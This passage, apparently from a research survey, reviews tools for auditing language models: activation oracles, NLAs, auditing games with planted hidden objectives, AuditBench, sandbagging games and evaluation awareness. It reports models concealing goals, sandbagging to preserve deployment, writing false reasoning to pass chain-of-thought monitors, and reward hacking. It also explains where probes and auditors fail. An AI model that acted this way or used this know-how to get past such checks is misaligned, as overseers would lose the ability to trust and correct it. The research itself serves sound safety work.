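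The wording of the question can also change the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on Pan and colleagues' data. Simple rewording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points, though their narrow training set probably made them more sensitive to wording than better-trained oracles would be. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted "out of ethical concern", which suggests its own answer. Because an oracle is a language model, it can give a plausible answer by agreeing with the suggestion, without reading anything from the activation. Such confabulations are hard to spot because they fit what the overseer already suspected. If an overseer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an NLA explanation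 that mentions Russian unprompted.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on new tasks. Another model judged 49.4% of the answers in one set to be vague or generic. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle kept giving the same numbers, including 10 and 12 for every problem.

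The researchers' most telling test used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally in the model's reasoning on both versions. The model's internal state should have differed between the versions even where the wording was identical. But the oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing information. It did better when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting the steering before any change was visible in the output.

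Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results come from how people score the answers. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question, but they assign "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, and an AUROC of 83%. This may not explain the earlier poor result on sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of 60%, which a bias towards "no" would explain only if they had scored bare yes-or-no answers.

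Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mostly by using better questions. They had another model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its words. The resulting oracles were less vague and confabulated less, though still often.

An easy check is to ask the oracle the same question several times. In a test where models were hiding a secret word, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. An overseer who can accept getting no answer in many cases could use this filter. It removes random guesses but not consistent errors, such as the repeated 10s and 12s.

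An oracle can learn a consistent error from its own training, even when that training is meant to familiarize it with the suspect model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word and found that this could make the oracles worse at naming it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret word, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word did so only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the oracles had received the information but learned not to report it. The effect was smaller with models that refused to discuss their secret at all. If an oracle trained on the suspect model reported no secret, an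 overseer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that there was none.

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if circumstances changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders by this standard, using odd behaviour that arose without special training. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

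The study used 1,294 proposed edits of this kind for Gemma, half of which had substantially changed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which edits had done so, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. None of the tools helped. Across settings, AUROC changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar on a second target model and when models from other companies made the predictions.

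The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA explanations contained a claim that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. An overseer with access to the model could make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes. The result matters more as a reason for caution on questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion influenced an answer.

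One defence of NLAs is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. The same researchers examined this by describing four puzzling behaviours from the original NLA paper to two older Claude models, which had no knowledge of that paper, and asking for likely causes. For each behaviour, the first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an overseer should ask a capable model for its guesses first, and credit the NLA only with what it adds to them.

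Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found tasks where an NLA did help. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so explanations can add less when the overseer has a better model available.

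They also showed that better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing the historical period of a text and at naming a plausible method when the model answered a maths problem immediately. A high FVE is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop.

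Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, with a second model, the judge, checking claims against the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. Applying it only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with little added vagueness. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state and neither rewarded nor penalised them, so the result does not show that those claims became more accurate.

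### Computing costs

Activation oracles take fairly little compute to train. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. NLAs take far more compute because their reinforcement learning stage involves two full language models. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, that stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

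NLAs also take a lot of computation to use. Each activation yields an explanation of about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and most full records of a coding agent's work are too long. An overseer therefore has to choose which parts to examine, and may choose the wrong ones. For comparison, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues spent about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model to study one odd behaviour with 10 to 15 prompt edits, not counting the cost of running the target model.

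Bazzani and Mossing tried to cover long transcripts with less computation by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and explaining the average. How well this works depends on how widely the model spreads the information across tokens. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool, and it invented a result without disclosing this. The explanations showed signs of the invention more often as the window widened, until it extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words were mostly readable at the start of a response, and any averaging made them harder to find. An overseer searching for an unknown problem would not know which width to use.

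## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviours

A tool can produce plausible descriptions of a model's activations without helping anyone find out what is wrong with the model. Researchers use auditing games to test whether a tool helps. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who do not know the flaw try to identify it. The first group knows the flaw, so it can grade the auditors and compare the tools they used.

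Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploited the biases of reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model was trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, mixed with other text. The paper supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disfavouring advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

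The resulting model put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, auditors had to find the single objective behind these behaviours. An overseer who noticed only the chocolate might train that behaviour away but leave the model still pursuing high scores from a faulty grader.

Four teams of people took part, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. Because the successful teams had both advantages, the result does not show how much access to the model's internals helped them.

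### The same game with AI auditors

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate another model. Researchers can run many copies of an agent from the same starting point, with and without a given tool, and compare their success rates to see how much the tool contributes.

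Bricken and colleagues built an agent that could chat with a model that had a hidden goal, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers also used this test while developing the agent.

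Bricken and colleagues considered interpretability tools and training-data search key to winning, but the two were hard to separate. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with one trained on text without those documents.

If the passages that most strongly activate an SAE feature come from the incriminating documents, looking up the feature amounts to searching the training data. An SAE may also have no feature for a concept that is rare in its own training text. Anthropic points out that the data behind a real flaw may be extremely rare, or that the flaw may not come from any specific data. An overseer could not count on an SAE in either case.

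Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text, on generic data only. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the game. Without access to the training data, auditors with the NLA found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA explanations that attributed this to known biases of reward models. Such explanations appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

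This removes much of the confounding, but perhaps not all. The NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford documents. Some explanations named the study, but the name could have come from those weights instead of the activation. An overseer could also start from a copy of a suspect model, so the method remains practical. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an overseer of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick.

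How much the NLA helped also depended on which training data the auditing agents could search. The NLA raised success rates for agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. These agents did better than those that could search all the data, because agents with data from later training stages spent most of their effort on it. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

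Even with an NLA, a single investigation without training data missed the motive more than five times out of six. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, an overseer would need 17 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.87^{17} \approx 0.91$. The overseer would still have to recognise which of the 17 reports were right.

None of these figures covers false alarms, because the model in the game always had a planted behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

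### AuditBench

Researchers can't tell from a single flawed model which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one hard-codes test cases for impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

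The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. At first, many of the models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 9% for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. They then trained every model against confessing, again in two ways. The milder way taught the model to imitate responses with the confession removed. The stronger way also penalised confessions and reduced the rates to 1% and 2%. Using each combination of planting method and training against confession for 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

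The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. This is a lenient standard, because an overseer who received ten suspicions would have to check them all. The agent investigated each model 16 times per configuration, for a total of 896 runs in each configuration.

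Three of the extra tools were unusual ways of prompting. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Each tool also came in an assisted version, where a second model wrote varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

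| Added to basic chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion leads mostly because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on the concealment training. Each kind of training produced 14 models, so the overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may reproduce similar text when asked to continue a document. As with the earlier SAE, the tool may be recovering training data that a naturally flawed model would not have.

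### Where internal tools helped and hurt

The five internal tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles (which answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering. They helped most on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, where they averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for basic chat. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they were on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than basic chat alone.

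The best internal tools were activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of model, though SAEs helped in particular cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With basic chat, the agent identified this bias in one version of the model in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, which showed features related to AI governance, the agent asked about AI policy and identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs. With activation oracles, it did so in 14 of 16.

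No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Assisted user sampling exposed two versions of this model, one in 15 of 16 runs and the other in 14 of 16. When the model had to write the user's message, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them.

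Agents did worst on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. Averaged across tools, they succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models, compared with 51.3% on the easiest type. Nine of the 12 extra tools made results worse, and none improved them by more than 2.1 points. An overseer does not know which type a real flaw would resemble, so the average across all 56 models poorly predicts the result of any one audit.

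### Why evidence did not become findings

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, they never tried it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions worked better partly because they did not depend on the agent's initiative.

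A tool could also distract the agent from a better approach. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involved. Agents that read its summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with behaviours that emerge over a long conversation. Agents identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in, and agents investigated these false admissions.

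The remaining cause was that agents failed to form the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test cases, SAEs showed a relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded tests. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues expect assisted tools to help less as agents improve.

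### Pando and the elicitation confounder

On the model that opposed AI regulation, activation oracles raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16, but assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each reached 15 without looking inside the model. Comparing the oracles only with basic chat would have overstated their usefulness. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, use the term "elicitation confounder" for this error of crediting an internal tool with a finding that ordinary questioning would also have produced.

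To control for it, they varied how well models explained themselves. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields in each input. In one scenario, a model chose whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

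One group of models learned to explain decisions faithfully by naming the fields that mattered. Another learned to give misleading explanations, citing a rule based on entirely different fields, such as whether the user was authorised. A third learned only to answer yes or no.

Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions already put to the model along with its answers, $V$ any explanation it has given in words, and $W$ the output of the internal tool. $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's answer to it. $\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of $Y$ that sees $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)$ is the accuracy of the best one that also sees $W$. Then

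$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

Here $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. Its unit in this formula is the nat, based on natural logarithms. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If the tool supplies 0.01 nats, the gain in accuracy is at most

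$$\sqrt{0.01/2} = \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points.

The limit follows from how far $W$ can change a prediction. If seeing $W$ moves the probability of a "yes" by $\delta$, the accuracy of the best guess rises by at most $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds $\delta$ by the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of this divergence over the possible values of $W$ equals the mutual information. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the stated limit holds.

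If a model has already explained its rule faithfully, $V$ removes most of the uncertainty about $Y$, so even a perfect internal tool can add little. The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore useless output. Real auditors do not always do so, as when honesty steering misled the agents. A real auditor can also gain more than the upper bound if the tool highlights a pattern in $D$ that the auditor had overlooked, although a better reading of the same answers would have produced that gain too.

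### What the internal tools measured

In the experiment, an auditor received the model's answers to ten random inputs, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Averages have a 90% confidence interval of about two percentage points either way.

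| Evidence added to the ten answers | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked better than using any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools never improved accuracy by more than half a point over the ten answers alone.

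A gradient measures how much the decision would shift if part of the input changed slightly. For each field $j$, the basic method computes

$$s_j = \sum_{t \in j} \left\| \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\|,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on input $x$, and $e_t$ is the vector representing token $t$ of the field. Relevance patching is a more elaborate way of tracing the decision back to the input. Both methods give high scores to fields that affect the decision.

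To test whether the other tools did the same, Zhong and colleagues examined what made the tools' scores vary in one scenario. With the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field belonged to the hidden rule explained only another 2%. Its scores mostly reflected what the input was about, which anyone could see by reading it. With relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%. SAE scores distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance.

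An auditor who knows which fields matter must still work out the threshold for each one. When explanations were missing, relevance patching therefore improved a score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. A rule with four fields has 16 branches, and ten random answers can't cover them all. Accuracy with relevance patching fell from 97% on rules with one field to 61% on rules with four. Relevance patching had its largest advantage when the auditor had the fewest answers to work from. With three answers instead of ten, it led by about 10 points where explanations were missing or misleading.

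Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. It used no internal information, yet it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, close to the gradient methods' scores. Although the program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, its scores suggest that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the answers, so part of the gain from using gradients might have been possible without them.

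An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The agent raised accuracy by another one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information inside the models.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Training a model narrowly on one flaw can make the flaw unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the activations of 33 model organisms (1 to 32 billion parameters) on unrelated text with those of the original models. The differences alone revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, and an agent that could read them did far better than one limited to prompting. Minder and colleagues conclude that these signals are artificially strong, since realistic training covers many aims at once and should leave weaker,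 more scattered traces.

Narrow training can also make a flaw harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured what else changes when researchers plant a behaviour. They tested 80 of the Pando models that had learned to answer without explanations. These models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 47% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. One of them produced no explanation when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who gets no explanation from such a model may be seeing damage from training, which is weak evidence of how a capable model would conceal its reasons.

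Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models to follow the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. This restored much of what the original training had damaged. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained their models. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

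More realistic models are not always easier to audit, however. Wang and colleagues planted three medical biases in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and prescribing low doses to Asian patients. Across the 163 versions they audited, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality. These correlations don't prove that realism itself changes what a tool can find. All three internal tools in the study helped uncover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find.

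The two studies give conflicting advice on building better test models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the flaw survives. Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, and advise against it unless there is another reason to do so. They prefer to blend the flawed model's weights with the original's:

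$$W_{\text{blend}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while moving other measures back towards the original. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful.

A more direct approach is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues did this in their study of prompt edits, where activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave no help, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

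Karvonen and colleagues think that planted flaws are easier than natural ones because they produce something unusual in the activations. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an auditor can check the activations at the start of its reply for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. They report that similar strategies work on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which is consistent with the NLA's success at the start of the assistant's turn. In natural cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a misleading name in some code, so nothing in the tools' output looks unusual.

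Most of this natural behaviour did not involve a hidden goal. A hidden goal that arose during ordinary training might still leave traces on unrelated prompts, as the planted ones do. To test this, researchers would need a model whose hidden goal they had already confirmed by other means.

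## Detecting deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

An accurate test score can still mislead an overseer in two ways. First, the model may have deliberately scored low, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, partly to decide how many safeguards they need, so a model that sandbags could reach users with too few. Second, the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and it may behave differently with real users.

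A model can recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform at the same time. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that when Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and sandbagged to preserve its deployment. Muse Spark's suspicions were easy to find because it wrote them down, which other models may not do.

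### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a red team against a blue team, each with three or four people. The red team prepared five language models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. A password restored their full performance, so the red team could confirm that they were holding back. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

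The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe. Cedar sandbagged on many of them, Oak only on the hacking challenges. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In phase two it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. After each phase it gave a probability that each model was sandbagging:

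| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly flagged all three benign models in phase one and two of them in phase two. In its phase-one report, the team wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the sandbagger it had missed. The team was right about Oak partly by mistake, because it was most suspicious of Oak's performance on reasoning puzzles, where Oak was not sandbagging.

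The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since winning required assigning at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. Taylor and colleagues also caution that general detection rates can't be estimated from so few models and a single blue team.

### Why outputs were not enough

Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, but when it sandbagged, its mistakes resembled those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One puzzle asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Cedar answered 8 and the smaller model answered 6. When given the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Nothing about the wrong answer looked deliberate, and the blue team found no suspicious behaviour in any of Cedar's transcripts.

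Yew really was Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing so that it appeared larger. The blue team expected the models to be more capable than the reference model, so it found Yew's ordinary failings suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. It therefore flagged Yew, which was performing at its full ability, and cleared a strong model that was deliberately underperforming. Automated readers made similar mistakes. One marked Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to a half.

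The blue team also tried to raise models' scores with worked examples and 16 different system prompts, reasoning that a sandbagging model would have more to gain. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Oak gained 8 percentage points on the hacking challenges, which rightly made the team more suspicious, but benign models often gained as much. Benign models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much a model could gain without sandbagging.

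The sandbaggers in this game did not need to plan their mistakes in writing. A model that does need to might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, but it might not. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which frontier models got sandbagging past chain-of-thought monitors 16% to 36% of the time by writing false reasoning.

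### What probes and extra training revealed

Deception probes gave the best evidence in phase one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and no other model's were as consistently raised. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores fell when they supplied the password. This held even when they controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probes were not just detecting wrong answers.

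The probes also raised false alarms. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and a larger set would have removed the effect. To test a probe on Oak, the team told the model to sandbag. The scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored the probe. But the team trusted probes in general too little to act on the good evidence against Cedar.

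In phase two, the blue team took one correct answer from a stronger model, trained a suspect model on it, and checked whether the suspect's score on that test jumped. A single example should teach a weak model very little, but it may stop a capable model from holding back. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the blue team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did the hacking challenge training after the game, Oak gained 35 points. The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain does not reliably show how much a model was sandbagging.

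Some benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models approached a perfect score at tic-tac-toe after training, but the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves.

Training a model on one test revealed sandbagging on another only when the sandbagging was broad. Training Cedar on one science example raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests revealed nothing. Training models not to refuse requests did not raise any scores.

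Once they knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights. The idea is that noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability. They measured

$$\xi = \frac{\max_\sigma A(\sigma)}{A(0)},$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is accuracy with noise of strength $\sigma$. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Sparse autoencoders showed features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in Cedar and Oak. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model also concerned refusal, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for sandbagging.

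Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples before measuring dangerous abilities, since this removes underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. However, an overseer cannot learn from this training whether the model was holding back on purpose, and deliberate underperformance would be a reason to distrust the model's other work. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may also have no correct examples to train on.

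Where nobody can supply expert answers, weaker ones may be enough to train a model to stop sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, used weaker models to supervise sandbagging models on maths, science and coding problems. Training them to imitate the weaker models' answers stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then restored full performance. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always led to reward hacking. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short, and that a model doing long research projects would have many more opportunities for subtle sabotage.

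Activations can also reveal some sandbaggers without extra demonstrations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a very strong anomaly in the activations of a sandbagging Gemma 2 model as it processed ordinary multiple-choice questions. This model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it was probably much easier to detect than Cedar. Its narrow training may also have left unusually clear traces.

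*Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to. The researchers changed what Kimi K2.6 believed about oversight, then told it that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. A low score in this setting shows that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on a real test.

### Awareness that a model does not state

Training with weak supervision worked only when the model could not tell training from real use, because otherwise it could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Awareness of being tested can also undermine behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

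Overseers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be being tested, but a low count may only mean that the model does not voice its suspicions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's results for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised an evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned it unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. An overseer who relied on unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

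Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test can also be unreliable, because the question may prompt it to connect clues it had not considered while working, and it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text, to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested as it responded. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check the NLA's explanation at each one for references to a test. They counted the whole transcript as aware if any explanation contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

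Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made three changes that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

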